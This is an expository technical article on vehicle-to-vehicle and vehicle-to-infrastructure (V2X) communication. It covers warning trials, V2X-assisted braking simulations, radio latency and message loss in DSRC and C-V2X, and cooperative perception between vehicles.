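The new software gave fewer false warnings, but it also gave drivers less notice of real threats. Intersection warnings fell from 901 in the first half of the trial to 126 in the second, and warnings at actual intersections fell from 349 to 119. Drivers in the second group each drove about a third fewer miles, which explains only part of the drop. When drivers pulled away from a stop, the old software had warned of cars more than 140 metres away, while the new software gave no warnings about cars beyond 45 metres.

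Nodine and colleagues also looked for missed warnings. They found 11 possible cases, all with the driver pulling away from a stop. They found none where both cars were moving, as in the blind-corner example, but this is weak evidence. In the 2,429 encounters they checked, the other car never reached the intersection within six seconds of the ego vehicle, so there were no close calls to warn about.

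The trial also could not measure how many crashes the warnings prevented. Its 127 drivers covered about 740,000 miles. At the urban crash rate for human drivers in the IIHS study of robotaxis, they would have had only about three crashes over that distance without warnings. The trial did show that radios from different manufacturers could exchange messages in ordinary traffic and that software could turn those messages into usable warnings. It also gave some reassurance about side effects. Evaluators found that 13 of the 2,384 warnings were false and startled, distracted or irritated the driver or led to needless braking, but none of these caused harm.

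### From warning the driver to braking the car

A warning must leave the driver time to respond. A surprised driver may take 1.5 seconds to start braking, so at 50 km/h the warning must come at least 2.5 seconds before impact. The automated car in the example needs only 1.5 seconds of warning. Earlier warnings are more often needless, because the other car has more time to stop or turn away, and a driver who gets too many needless warnings learns to ignore them.

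An automated vehicle can use the same message more flexibly, as one more estimate of where another car is. If the message is doubtful, the vehicle can slow slightly and brake harder once its sensors confirm the danger, with little harm done if there is none. But in a driverless vehicle, nobody is there to disregard a message that is plainly wrong.

Engineers at Bosch simulated a system in which a person drives but the car can brake by itself. In *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations*, Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues (2025) replayed 925 real crashes from a German database with automatic braking added. In each crash, the front of a car had hit the side of another car or a bicycle.

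The simulated car brakes in two stages. A status message can trigger only partial braking, at 4 metres per second squared. Full emergency braking, at 9 metres per second squared, requires the car's own camera or radar to detect the other road user. Industry safety rules require strong assurance about the data used to trigger emergency braking, because a false trigger could cause a crash, and standard V2X messages don't provide that assurance. Zimmermann and colleagues treat braking of up to 4 metres per second squared as exempt from this requirement.

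Emergency braking that used only data from one camera and one radar avoided 36% of the crashes. With messages, the results depended heavily on how early partial braking could start.

| Earliest start of partial braking | Crashes avoided by message-triggered braking alone | Crashes avoided by both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds before impact | 74% | 88% |
| 1.5 seconds | 57% | 82% |
| 1.25 seconds | 41% | 76% |

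Weak braking has to start early to prevent a crash. With the delays that Zimmermann and colleagues assume, a car braking at 4 metres per second squared can stop from about 52 km/h if it starts two seconds before impact, but only from about 30 km/h if it starts 1.25 seconds before. Starting early also increases the risk of braking for a car that would have stopped anyway. The simulation cannot show how often this unnecessary braking would happen, because all 925 cases ended in a crash.

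The other assumptions also favour V2X. Every car and bicycle transmits, and messages always get through at distances up to 56 metres, though this range is cautious compared with the 85 metres used above. The crashes are more realistic than those in earlier studies, where vehicles approached at right angles and constant speed. Several of those studies found that V2X braking could prevent all or nearly all collisions. Real drivers steer and accelerate at the last moment, which is one reason the figure here is no higher than 88%.

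The sensors' inability to see around corners explains only part of the gap between 36% and 88%. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the sensor-based brake failed because of late detection in 13% of the 925 crashes. In 28%, the road was more slippery than the system assumed, so it braked too late. In another 15%, it waited because the driver could still have steered clear. When they gave the system the true grip of the road and removed the wait, sensors alone avoided 62% of the crashes, and late detection accounted for 14%.

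The second result is closer to the case of a self-driving vehicle, which has no driver to wait for but would still have to estimate the grip. However, the simulation keeps the human driver's approach speed. A self-driving vehicle that slowed for the blind corner would avoid some of that 14% without receiving a message.

### Which saves more lives

Zimmermann and colleagues tested a scenario in which everyone transmits. Boran, Bostrom and colleagues (2012), in *Saving Lives with V2X versus On-Board Sensing Systems*, asked which technology would save more lives in the years before everyone does. They acknowledged that communication could in theory prevent nearly all accidents, but thought its main weakness was the long period when many vehicles and roads would lack it.

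*Towards Crash-Free Driving* (Sander, 2018), a later thesis by one of the co-authors, reports that the comparison covered four crash-avoidance technologies and used American crash data with two scenarios for how quickly new equipment spreads. Onboard sensing saved substantially more lives until every vehicle was equipped, because the first car with automatic brakes can brake for any car its sensors detect, while the first car with a radio has no other equipped car to communicate with.

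That argument has grown stronger because sensors have spread much faster than radios. By 2021, according to Feifel and colleagues, more than half of new vehicles in the United States, Japan and Europe had some form of sensor-based driver assistance. But a car can have both technologies, and Sander himself expects automatic braking at intersections to work substantially better with V2X than without it. When he replayed 384 crashes in which a car turned left across oncoming traffic, he found that a turning car with only onboard sensing could hardly ever avoid the crash at speeds above 40 km/h.

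A self-driving vehicle cannot drive without sensors, so its designer only has to decide whether adding a radio is worth the cost, which depends on how many of the cars around it transmit.

### A car braking two vehicles ahead

Other vehicles can also block a driver's view. Harding and colleagues name a third warning that they thought only V2V could provide, the emergency electronic brake light. When a car brakes hard, it broadcasts a message, and drivers further back receive a warning even if they cannot see the car.

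Suppose three cars are travelling in line at 108 km/h (30 metres per second). The first brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The driver of the second, 30 metres behind, is not paying attention and swerves into the next lane 2.5 seconds later without braking. The ego vehicle is third, 45 metres (1.5 seconds) behind the second car. Unless its sensors can detect the first car through or beneath the second, it detects that car only after the swerve. Half a second later it brakes at the same rate, but it needs another 10 metres to stop and hits the first car at about 43 km/h.

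If the ego vehicle received a message when the first car began to brake, it could stop behind that car by braking at only 3.5 metres per second squared. The middle car would not need a radio. Without the message, the ego vehicle could still stop in time by keeping a gap of a little over 1.8 seconds, just as it can approach the blind corner safely by slowing down. However, no ordinary following distance would be enough if the middle car drove straight into the first, because it would then stop far more abruptly than any car can by braking.

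There is little evidence for this warning. NHTSA did not estimate its benefits, and the Ann Arbor trial produced too few warnings for Nodine and colleagues to analyse, because the braking that triggers it is rare in city traffic. The trial's forward collision warnings, which alert a driver to a slower or stopped car ahead, suggest that false warnings are a likely problem. About two thirds of those from the built-in systems were for a car outside the driver's path, often in the next lane. For stopped cars, only 10% were correct, probably because the system was judging their lane from further away. A brake warning also depends on identifying the other car's lane, and the driver may not be able to see that car.

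A self-driving vehicle could handle some of this uncertainty by braking in two stages. In the example, it could slow at a mild 2 metres per second squared on receiving the message and brake hard only after the second car had swerved away. It would then stop about 16 metres short of the first car. If the message turned out to concern a car in another lane, the vehicle would have lost only a little speed.

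## The radio link: delay, lost messages and rival standards

The calculation in the three-car example left out message delay, so the ego vehicle could respond the moment the first car braked. Real messages take time to prepare, send and check, and some never arrive.

### From the sender's position fix to the receiver's planner

Suppose a car that sends ten status messages a second begins to brake. Its satellite receiver and motion sensors first produce a new estimate of its position and speed. The car then waits for its next sending time, which is up to 100 milliseconds away and 50 on average. Its computer puts the data into the standard format and adds a digital signature so that receivers can check the source. The radio waits for its turn on the channel and transmits. The receiving vehicle decodes the signal, verifies the signature and passes the data to its planner, the software that chooses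 its path and speed. A planner that runs ten times a second picks up the change after another 50 milliseconds on average.

The table gives rough averages on an uncrowded channel for DSRC and for LTE-V2X, the fourth-generation version of C-V2X.

| Step | DSRC | LTE-V2X |
|---|---|---|
| Position fix | 30 ms | 30 ms |
| Wait for the next sending time | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| Building and signing the message | 3 ms | 3 ms |
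| Channel access | 1 ms | 15 ms |
| Transmission | 1 ms | 1 ms |
| Decoding | 3 ms | 3 ms |
| Verification | 2 ms | 2 ms |
| Wait for the planner | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| Total | 140 ms | 154 ms |

A car travels 1.9 metres at 50 km/h and 4.3 metres at 110 km/h during the total DSRC delay. For LTE-V2X, the distances are 2.1 and 4.7 metres. Most of the delay comes from the two 50-millisecond waits, which a faster radio would not shorten.

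Published figures for radio latency usually cover only the middle stages in the table. Automotive Testing Technology International reports measurements of 13.5 to 28.3 milliseconds for LTE-V2X, with an average of 19.1. *Latency Components in 5G for Edge Application Discovery and Proximity Services* (2026) cites averages of about 25 milliseconds for C-V2X and 10 for ITS-G5, the European form of DSRC, and contrasts them with the 3 to 10 milliseconds often quoted from the standards. The figures also depend on where the measurement starts. *Assessing the impact of CAM messages in vehicular communications* (Charpentier, Slamnik-Krijestorac and Marquez-Barja, 2022) measures from when the software begins to build the message to when the receiver has fully decoded it. This still excludes the position fix, the wait for the next sending time and the planner.

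A car at 110 km/h travels 4 metres during a delay of 140 milliseconds, but the receiver can correct for this when it locates the sender. Each message includes the time of its measurement, and satellite signals keep the vehicles' clocks synchronised, so the receiver can project the sender's position forward along its last known course. If the sender has held its speed, the projection is almost exact. If it started braking at 6 metres per second squared just after the measurement, the projected position is only 6 centimetres out after 140 milliseconds. However, an ego vehicle moving at 110 km/h also travels 4 metres before its planner can respond.

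### The age of the newest message

Latency describes a message that arrived. Until the next one does, the information continues to age. With the DSRC times in the table, a measurement is 40 milliseconds old when it becomes available to the planner. The next one follows 100 milliseconds later, so by then the first is 140 milliseconds old. If two messages in a row are lost, the ego vehicle has to rely on the old one for three intervals, and its age reaches

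3 × 100 + 40 = 340 milliseconds

In that time a car covers 4.7 metres at 50 km/h and 10.4 metres at 110 km/h. If the sender began to brake just after its last successful message, the projected position is off by only about 35 centimetres, but the projected speed is 7 km/h too high. Eliminating the radio's 5-millisecond delay would hardly change these numbers, whereas receiving one of the two lost messages would reduce the data's age by at least 100 milliseconds.

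A lost message leaves a longer gap when the sender transmits less often. Under the European rules, a car at a steady 50 km/h sends a message about every 0.29 seconds, so if two in a row are lost, the receiver's information is 0.9 seconds old by the time the next one arrives. Hard braking triggers more frequent messages, which shortens the gap.

How often a link loses two messages in a row depends on whether the losses are independent. *Toward Safe and Energy-Efficient 5G NR V2X Communications in Rural Environments* (2025) assumes that they are, to make the mathematics tractable. On that assumption, if a vehicle sends ten messages a second and 90% are delivered, two or more in a row are lost about once every 11 seconds. At 99% delivery, this happens about once every 17 minutes.

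In practice, lost messages tend to cluster, because a lorry that blocks one message will probably block the next. In the road tests by Parra and colleagues, when the two cars had a clear view of each other, nearly every message arrived. But slightly more than 1% of the updates came more than 200 milliseconds after the previous one, mainly at long distances where something blocked the view. Such gaps may not show up in an average delivery rate, so *Exploiting Repetitions and Interference Cancellation for the 6G-V2X Sidelink Autonomous Mode* (2026) also reports the "wireless blind spot" probability, the chance that two vehicles receive nothing from each other during a given period.

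### Listen-before-talk in DSRC

All the cars in an area share the same radio channel, and if two nearby cars transmit at once, a receiver may be unable to decode either message. DSRC deals with this much as Wi-Fi does. A radio with a message to send checks the channel and transmits if it stays free for roughly a tenth of a millisecond. If another radio is already transmitting, the radio with the new message waits for the channel to clear, then counts down a random number of very short steps before sending. The random numbers usually prevent waiting cars from transmitting at the same time, but with 16 numbers to choose from, two cars pick the same one one time in 16.

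In ordinary Wi-Fi, the receiver confirms each message and the sender repeats any that go unconfirmed. A status message goes to every vehicle and device in range, so no single receiver confirms it. The sender doesn't learn if its message collided with another, and sends its next one a tenth of a second later.

Checking the channel works only if each sender can detect the others. Suppose car B is in the middle of a long line of cars, with A far ahead and C far behind. A and C can both reach B but are too far apart to detect each other. Each finds the channel free and transmits, and the two messages collide at B. Engineers call A and C hidden senders.

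Schmidt, Kloiber and colleagues (2011), in *Degradation of Communication Range in VANETs Caused by Interference 2.0*, measured this effect on an airport runway near Munich. They parked a receiving car between a sender and an interfering car that transmitted almost constantly. Without interference, the sender's range was about 1,000 metres. With the interfering car 1,000 metres from the receiver, the sender had to come within 450 metres before all its messages arrived. With the interfering car 350 metres away, delivery never reached 100% at any distance. The single hidden sender cut the range by 50% to 70% overall.

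The interfering car represented a traffic jam, since no ordinary car transmits continuously. In the researchers' earlier simulation, an ambulance approached such a jam from behind and could not detect many of the cars further ahead. At the highest message rate, its range to the last car in the queue fell by 90%, so drivers at the back, who most need the warning, would have received it only when the ambulance was about 100 metres away.

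A city trial showed a similar effect with two moving vehicles. In *A City-Scale ITS-G5 Network for Next-Generation Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2018), delivery from the roadside units to a vehicle differed by 30% depending on whether a second vehicle was in the same coverage area. Every radio sent a message every 10 milliseconds, ten times the usual rate for a car, so the channel was much busier than two vehicles would normally make it.

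### Reserved slots in LTE-V2X

LTE-V2X divides the channel into slots one millisecond long, and each slot into several frequency bands. Under a method called semi-persistent scheduling, a car that needs to send ten messages a second records which slots other cars used over the past second. It discards those that nearby cars have reserved, picks at random from the quietest of the rest and uses the same slot every 100 milliseconds. It keeps the slot for a random number of messages between 5 and 15. It then chooses again or, depending on the settings, may keep the slot for another round.

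Reservations make the channel more orderly because each car can predict when the others will transmit, but they also make message collisions last longer. If two cars choose new slots at about the same time, neither can see the other's choice, and both may pick the same one. Their messages then collide every 100 milliseconds until one car switches slots. Neither car notices the collisions, because a car cannot receive while it is transmitting.

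If both cars choose again at the end of their first round, their transmissions collide for about eight messages on average, or 0.8 seconds. A car travelling at 110 km/h covers 25 metres in that time. If each car instead keeps its slot with a probability of 80%, the highest the standard allows, the overlap lasts between two and three seconds on average. Cars nearby may still decode the stronger of the two signals, but the two cars receive nothing from each other. They also miss each other's messages when they transmit in the same millisecond on different frequency bands. Each car can break up the run of losses by occasionally sending a message outside its reserved slot.

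*NS3Learn* (2026) lists four causes of lost messages from earlier work on LTE-V2X: collisions, a receiver that is busy transmitting, a signal too weak to detect, and a detectable signal too distorted to decode. Hidden senders cause collisions here too, since two cars out of range of each other can reserve the same slot and disrupt reception for a car between them. *NS3Learn* also notes that the scheduler performs worse with irregular messages. Reserving a slot every 100 milliseconds therefore suits European status messages poorly, because their timing varies with the car's movement.

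The reserved slots must also be synchronized across all cars, so LTE-V2X radios take their timing from satellites. U.S. DOT's *LTE-V2X Analysis* therefore describes tests in which the radios lose the satellite signal, as they might in a tunnel. A DSRC radio does not need this timing because it can send at any moment, although the position in its message still comes mostly from satellites.

Neither LTE-V2X nor DSRC is clearly better overall. *Benchmarking the Cooperative Awareness Service at Application Layer* (2021) compared them with equally good radio signals and found that LTE-V2X mostly performed better, while DSRC gave slightly more accurate positions for nearby vehicles.

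### Congestion control and its price

Neither method can add capacity to a full channel. At DSRC's usual 6 megabits per second, a 350-byte status message takes about half a millisecond, plus a short pause before the next. The channel can therefore carry about 1,600 messages a second if none collide. Collisions become common well below that rate, so suppose the limit is 1,000.

In a traffic jam on a six-lane motorway, with one vehicle every 10 metres in each lane, a car has 360 vehicles within 300 metres. If each sent ten messages a second, the total would be 3,600 a second. To stay within the limit, each has to send fewer than three a second.

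Radios make this reduction automatically. Each one measures the channel busy ratio, the share of the channel occupied over the last 100 milliseconds, and sends less often or at lower power as the ratio rises. Information is therefore older in the places with the most vehicles. At 2.8 messages a second, it gets 1.1 seconds old if two messages in a row are lost.

In a jam moving at 20 km/h, a car covers only 6 metres in 1.1 seconds, so the longer interval does little harm among the queuing cars. It matters more to a car approaching the end of the queue at 110 km/h, which covers 34 metres in that time. American rules reduce the risk by letting a car send a message early when it brakes hard or departs from the course receivers would predict for it.

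In 2021 and 2022, the U.S. Department of Transportation ran controlled field tests of LTE-V2X in which stationary radios imitated congested traffic. Yılmaz (2025), in *Simulated versus Field Test LTE V2X Per Performance*, compared the message losses in those tests with a simulation for radios sending every 100 milliseconds, every 600 milliseconds and with congestion control. The simulated losses were within the field test's margin of error at 600 milliseconds and with congestion control, but not always at 100 milliseconds. Yılmaz then simulated 1,500 devices with congestion control and 252 devices sending every 100 milliseconds. If congestion control lengthens the interval to 600 milliseconds, both groups send about 2,500 messages a second and load the channel almost equally. Six times as many vehicles can then take part, but two losses in a row leave a gap of more than 1.8 seconds between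 received messages.

Crowding can also lengthen the wait for a slot. In the laboratory tests in 5GAA's *V2X Technology Functional and Performance Benchmark Testing* (2018), 95% of LTE-V2X messages arrived within 22 milliseconds on a quiet channel and within 99 milliseconds on a crowded one. The testers had set limits of 20 and 100 milliseconds on the wait, and the delay rose almost to the higher limit. Fewer than 10% of messages were lost in the crowded case. A car at 110 km/h travels 2.4 metres in the extra 77 milliseconds, which is less than the extra distance it travels when a single message is lost.

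### Range with and without a clear view

5GAA is an industry association that promotes C-V2X. Ford and Qualcomm, which sells C-V2X chips, ran its tests. The table gives the distance over which at least 90% of messages arrived.

| Test | DSRC | LTE-V2X |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 675 m | 1,175 m |
| Lorry directly in front of one car | 125 m | 425 m |
| Crossing with lorries blocking the view | 375 m | 875 m |

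In the first test, the engineers reduced the power of both radios so that their ranges would fit on a 1,350-metre track. The comparison between the radios is therefore more useful than the distances measured.

Tests by others mostly also find that C-V2X has the longer range, but by a smaller margin. Zhong, Cordova and colleagues (2021), in *Field Tests on DSRC and C-V2X Range of Reception on Utah Roadways*, drove past roadside units in Salt Lake City and along a mountain motorway with both kinds of radio set to the same maximum power. The range of C-V2X was about 25% longer on average, though the advantage varied from 5% to 163% between routes. Both radios nearly always exceeded the 300 metres the state expected. In motorway tests, Maglogiannis, Naudts and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental V2X Evaluation for C-V2X and ITS-G5 Technologies*, also found that C-V2X generally had a longer range,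 while ITS-G5 had lower latency in light traffic. The range is longer partly because LTE-V2X uses a stronger error-correcting code and can send each message twice.

A small test in the Philippines had the opposite result. For *Preliminary Comparison of Empirical Performance Between DSRC and CV2X*, Raro, Martinez and colleagues (2025) sent messages from a simulated emergency vehicle to a roadside unit. At 200 metres on an open highway, DSRC delivered 99.97% of messages and LTE-V2X delivered 49%. But the LTE-V2X radio lost a tenth of its messages even at 50 metres with nothing in the way, which suggests a fault in that set-up rather than a limit of the technology. The researchers suspect the radio had trouble keeping its satellite lock. They also sent only 100 LTE-V2X messages per run, at one a second, compared with 1,000 for DSRC.

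Obstacles matter more than the choice of radio. *Empirical Study of DSRC Performance Based on Safety Pilot Model Deployment Data* (2016) analysed messages sent to roadside equipment by 1,050 vehicles in the Ann Arbor trial. Buildings and other vehicles blocking the signal affected range and message delivery most, and the position of the antenna on the car also made a noticeable difference. Weather had little effect, which gives radio an advantage over cameras and lidar in fog.

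The share of messages delivered falls unevenly with distance, even on an open road. *Exploring the Practical Limits of Cooperative Awareness in Vehicular Communications* (2015), which reports measurements at test sites in four European countries, attributes this mainly to reflections from the road surface. At some distances the reflected wave arrives out of step with the direct one and partly cancels it, so a car can lose contact at one distance and regain it further away.

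The range of 85 to 115 metres used for the blind corner comes from *Vehicle-to-Vehicle IEEE 802.11p performance measurements at urban intersections* (Schumacher, Tchouankem and colleagues, 2012), which tested DSRC radios with varied car positions and traffic. That is less than a third of the 375 metres that 5GAA's testers obtained with DSRC at a crossing where two rental lorries blocked the view. Radio waves get around a lorry far more easily than around a row of buildings, so Schumacher and colleagues' result is the better guide for a driver at an old town crossing. Zimmermann and colleagues assume an even shorter range of 56 metres in their braking simulation, because they took from the literature a distance at which more than 90% of messages arrive.

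### Why the two families cannot exchange messages

DSRC and C-V2X radios cannot decode each other's signals, even when they send the same status message, because they turn the data into radio waves differently. A DSRC receiver picks up an LTE-V2X message only as noise that occupies the channel. The basic unit of a DSRC signal lasts 8 microseconds, and that of an LTE-V2X signal about 67. The two also use different error-correcting codes, and a DSRC transmission can start at any moment, while an LTE-V2X transmission must fit a time slot.

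If every car had a radio and the fleet were split evenly between the families, only half of all pairs of cars could exchange messages. Putting both radios in a car solves this but costs more, and each family needs its own channel to prevent interference. Roadside units can use both more easily. Zhong and colleagues ran both radios at once on separate channels in the Utah roadside units and found no statistically significant change in range in 14 of 18 comparisons. National decisions about radio spectrum largely determine which family a car needs.

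NR-V2X, the fifth-generation version of C-V2X, adds a third kind of signal. LTE-V2X radios cannot decode it, so a car needs both versions to communicate with old and new C-V2X vehicles. NR-V2X can use slots half as long as those of LTE-V2X, which shortens the wait, and it can carry more data. With the settings in *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety* (2026), a single packet holds up to 1,180 bytes, more than three ordinary status messages. If the next packet is too large for the reserved space, the radio must find a new slot.

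NR-V2X also lets a receiver confirm a message or ask for it again when the sender is addressing one vehicle or a defined group, which suits exchanges such as merge requests. Ordinary status messages are still broadcast without confirmation. Todisco and Bazzi (2026) explain in *Can NR-V2X Sidelink support A2A links?* that the mobile network can assign transmission slots where there is coverage, and that the radios choose their own elsewhere. When the radios choose, two cars can still pick the same slot.

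Early road results are good, but the tests are small. *Validation and Performance Analysis of 5G-NR-V2X-Based Services in Real-Road Environments*, by Lee, An and colleagues, reports a 2025 test in which two cars drove past four roadside units in Pangyo, South Korea. On average, 99.98% of messages arrived, with a latency of 2.8 milliseconds. *5G-NR-V2X-Based Real-Road Communication Performance Verification*, by Lee, Wang and colleagues, reports a later Korean test with blocked views. With a large lorry parked between two stationary cars, 97% to 99% of messages arrived at about 20 metres. At 101 metres, one car received 94.8% and the other 97.6% with the same model of radio. The researchers attributed the gap to differences between the cars and how the radios were installed. At a city crossing where buildings restricted the view, 96% to 98% of messages arrived at 50 metres.

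Both tests used only two cars, so they could not show how the radio performs on a crowded channel, where an improvement over LTE-V2X would be most useful. In 2025 the car parts supplier Valeo and the software company Marben demonstrated sensor sharing over the new radio in Paris, including a warning about a pedestrian at an obstructed crossing. 5GAA's *Driving the Future* describes this as the first such demonstration on the road.

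### The trip through a mobile network

A message that goes through a base station and a nearby server typically takes about 20 to 50 milliseconds over a good 5G connection. 5GAA's *China Brings Connected Vehicles to Life in Shanghai* reports a delay below 20 milliseconds in a demonstration on an upgraded 5G network. A car at 110 km/h travels only 1.5 metres in 50 milliseconds, so the average delay does not rule out the mobile network for most warnings.

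The slowest messages are a bigger problem than the average delay. A message may be slow because the connection is weak or overloaded, or because the vehicle has to establish a new one. *Latency Components in 5G* cites median times of 35 to 60 milliseconds on fourth-generation networks just to look up a server's internet address. The server also has to know which vehicles are near the danger, and if they belong to different manufacturers or network operators, those companies' systems have to exchange the data. A direct broadcast requires none of these steps, because the cars close enough to receive it are usually the ones that need it.

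Coverage can favour either cellular or direct links. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) compared 5G with DSRC in a live test area in Modena, Italy. 5G performed consistently across the area, while DSRC worked only near roadside units, where its losses were low and stable. In the simulations in *Multi-RATs Support to Improve V2X Communication* (2018), direct messages arrived sooner. When messages had to reach cars up to 300 metres away, however, broadcasting from a base station did better in one of the cases. Sending messages over both links can combine these advantages.

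The mobile network therefore suits information that stays true for seconds or minutes, such as reports of ice or roadworks. It is poorly suited to warning that a car two vehicles ahead is braking, because the ego vehicle cannot wait for a slow message and the braking may happen where coverage is poor.

### Onboard perception takes time too

A camera running at 30 images a second takes one every 33 milliseconds, and a lidar that turns ten times a second scans a given spot every 100 milliseconds. The software then takes tens of milliseconds to find objects in the data. It may also wait for two or three images before treating a new object as real, because braking for a shadow or a reflection is dangerous.

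Zimmermann and colleagues allow 200 milliseconds for the car's own sensors to detect another vehicle and 300 for V2X, both based on discussions with experts. The V2X figure is cautious, because with the DSRC times above a message takes 90 milliseconds on average to reach the planner, so 300 leaves room for two lost messages. On their assumptions, the sensors detect a car in plain view 100 milliseconds sooner than V2X does, in which time a car travels 1.4 metres at 50 km/h and 3.1 metres at 110 km/h.

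At the blind corner, this difference hardly matters. At the cautious range of 56 metres, both cars are travelling at 50 km/h and are each 40 metres from the conflict point. After 300 milliseconds for the message and another 120 for the brakes to respond, the ego vehicle can stop by braking at 2.9 metres per second squared. If two more messages are lost, it must brake at 3.1. Onboard sensors would first detect the other car 10 metres from the conflict point, too late for the ego vehicle to stop even if the sensors needed no processing time.

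Radio has less of an advantage over a camera when the car braking directly ahead is in full view. A message with the brake command becomes available after 90 milliseconds on average, while a camera that detects the brake lights may need 200 milliseconds. If two messages are lost, the radio takes 290 milliseconds and the camera is faster.

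## Sharing what each vehicle sees

A status message describes only the vehicle that sends it. An older car without a radio or a pedestrian behind a van stays hidden, however well the link works. In cooperative perception, vehicles and roadside units also send what their sensors detect, so one vehicle or unit can reveal many road users that transmit nothing.

Sharing detections matters most while few vehicles have radios. Suppose 10% of vehicles are equipped and a car is approaching from behind a building. There is a 10% chance that the car can broadcast its own position. If five other vehicles can see it, the chance that at least one of them can report it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the same five vehicles can see a pedestrian without a transmitter, sharing raises the chance that the pedestrian can be reported from zero to 41%. A roadside unit with a view of the crossing could report both the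 car and the pedestrian however few vehicles are equipped, as long as the ego vehicle has a receiver.

### Raw data, features or objects

Cooperative systems differ mainly in how much the sender processes its data before transmitting. In early fusion, the sender transmits raw data such as lidar points, which the ego vehicle combines with its own before detecting objects. If the lidars on two vehicles each receive three echoes from a distant child, three points may be too few for either vehicle's software to recognise the child, but six from different sides may be enough. However, raw data takes a lot of bandwidth. A lidar sweep of 100,000 points, at 16 bytes a point, is 12.8 megabits, so ten sweeps a second need 128 megabits per second. A DSRC channel carries about 6 megabits per second, shared by everyone in range.

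In late fusion, each vehicle detects objects by itself and sends only a list of their positions, sizes, speeds and types. Sending 20 objects ten times a second, at about 50 bytes each, takes 80 kilobits per second. *CooperDrive* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system built into two cars, needed about 90 kilobits per second. Late fusion also works between vehicles with different sensors and software. But if neither vehicle recognises the child from its own three points, the child will be missing from both lists.

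Intermediate fusion falls between the two. The sender's neural network converts its sensor data into a grid of the scene from above, where each cell holds numbers (features) that summarise what the sensors registered there. The ego vehicle combines this grid with its own and then looks for objects. One well-known method, F-Cooper, keeps the larger of the two values for each feature. Another, V2X-ViT, learns how much weight to give each sender in each part of the scene. The vehicles need compatible networks, because a network cannot use features from another network that learned different ones.

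Intermediate fusion needs less bandwidth than sharing raw lidar data only after compression, though researchers often present it as a compromise on bandwidth. Qu and colleagues report that F-Cooper, V2X-ViT and two similar methods need more than 660 megabits per second, about five times the rate for raw lidar data in the example above. Zhang and colleagues describe ways to reduce this, such as Where2comm, which sends only the parts of the grid that probably contain something important. The sender may then discard a faint trace of an object that the ego vehicle could have confirmed.

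Most research concerns intermediate fusion, while the message standards use late fusion. Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues explain in *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can improve* (2025) that ETSI and SAE chose object lists because raw data and features would strain the limited radio spectrum. Even with object lists, 67 vehicles each sending 90 kilobits per second would fill a DSRC channel, even if no messages collided. Many published accuracy figures therefore come from systems that today's direct radios could not support on a busy road.

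### Lining up two views of the same street

A sender measures where an object is relative to itself. To use that measurement, the ego vehicle first converts it to a position on a shared map:

object's position = sender's position + measured offset, rotated by the sender's heading

Any error in the sender's position shifts every object it reports by the same amount. An error in its heading shifts distant objects more, and a one-degree error moves an object 50 metres from the sender by about 0.9 metres. Delay also causes error, but the ego vehicle can correct most of it by projecting each object's position forward in time, as it does with status messages.

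The software then has to decide which reports describe the same object. Suppose the ego vehicle detects a car and a message reports a car 2.5 metres from that position. These could be two reports of one car or correct reports of two cars in neighbouring lanes. Merging all reports within 3 metres of each other will sometimes turn two real cars into one, while merging only those within 1 metre will sometimes leave one car counted twice, with the extra one known as a ghost vehicle.

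When the software matches two reports to the same object, it averages them and gives more weight to the more precise one. With typical errors of 0.5 metres for the ego vehicle's own sensors and 2 metres for the message, standard weighting gives the message a weight of only 6%. This weighting assumes that the errors are independent. If the sender has already included a third car's report, and the ego vehicle has also received that report directly, simple averaging counts it twice. Mohammadisarab and colleagues use a more cautious formula, covariance intersection, for reports that share an unknown amount of information.

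They tested the whole process in a simulation of a four-lane motorway where half of the vehicles shared object lists. With only its own sensors, the ego vehicle located 71% of the vehicles within 50 metres to an accuracy of 5 metres, because other traffic blocked its view of the rest. With shared lists and no errors, it located about 98%, even at distances of several hundred metres. Lost messages had little effect, since an average of 3.4 equipped vehicles detected each object and any of them could report it.

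Positioning errors caused more trouble. With a typical satellite error of 2 metres, the ego vehicle counted an average of about one vehicle too many in each 50-metre band of distance. With very poor sensors as well, it counted about four too many. This case pessimistically assumes a typical error of 5 metres for an object 100 metres away, far more than with lidar. Even with these sensors, sharing raised the proportion of real vehicles located at short range from 50% to about 75%.

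A ghost in plain view does limited harm, because the ego vehicle's own sensors can show that the space is empty. They cannot do this when the ghost is behind a building, and the vehicle may brake unnecessarily. More accurate positioning would prevent many ghosts. Qu and colleagues' cars compare lidar data with a map, much as Waymo's do. On recorded drives, this method reduced the average error from 2.26 metres to 0.52. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026), which describes a real car linked to a simulated copy of its test track, also identifies positioning as the main problem. Positioning error beyond a moderate level affected the results more than rain or darkness did.

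### How researchers score detection

Most studies of cooperative perception report average precision (AP). The software draws a box around each object it detects and assigns the box a level of confidence. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the object's true outline enough. The overlap is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover, and researchers often require at least 0.5. For a car 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide, a box of the right size passes if it is off by no more than 1.5 metres lengthways or 67 centimetres sideways. For a pedestrian half a metre across, the limit is 17 centimetres.

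Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the software finds. If the software also reports lower-confidence boxes, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the mean precision over the whole range of recall. A system scores 100% if it finds every object without a false alarm, and much less if it misses many objects or reports many that aren't there.

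### Gains on recorded traffic

The size of the gain depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception*, Zhao, Tang and Zhang (2026) used much the same detection software, based on lidar and V2X-ViT, to examine two datasets from real roads (DAIR-V2X and V2X-Real) and one from a simulator (V2X-Sim).

DAIR-V2X contains recordings from real intersections, each made by one car and one roadside unit. Adding the roadside unit's data raised average precision for cars by 7.1 percentage points, from 68.5% to 75.6%. V2X-Real includes several vehicles and roadside units, and its score is an average over cars, lorries and pedestrians. The V2X-Real paper reported that cooperation raised this score by 14.6 points, from 21.2% to 35.8%. Zhao and colleagues retrained the cooperative system and reached 40.3%, but they did not retrain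 the single-vehicle system, so they did not measure the gain themselves.

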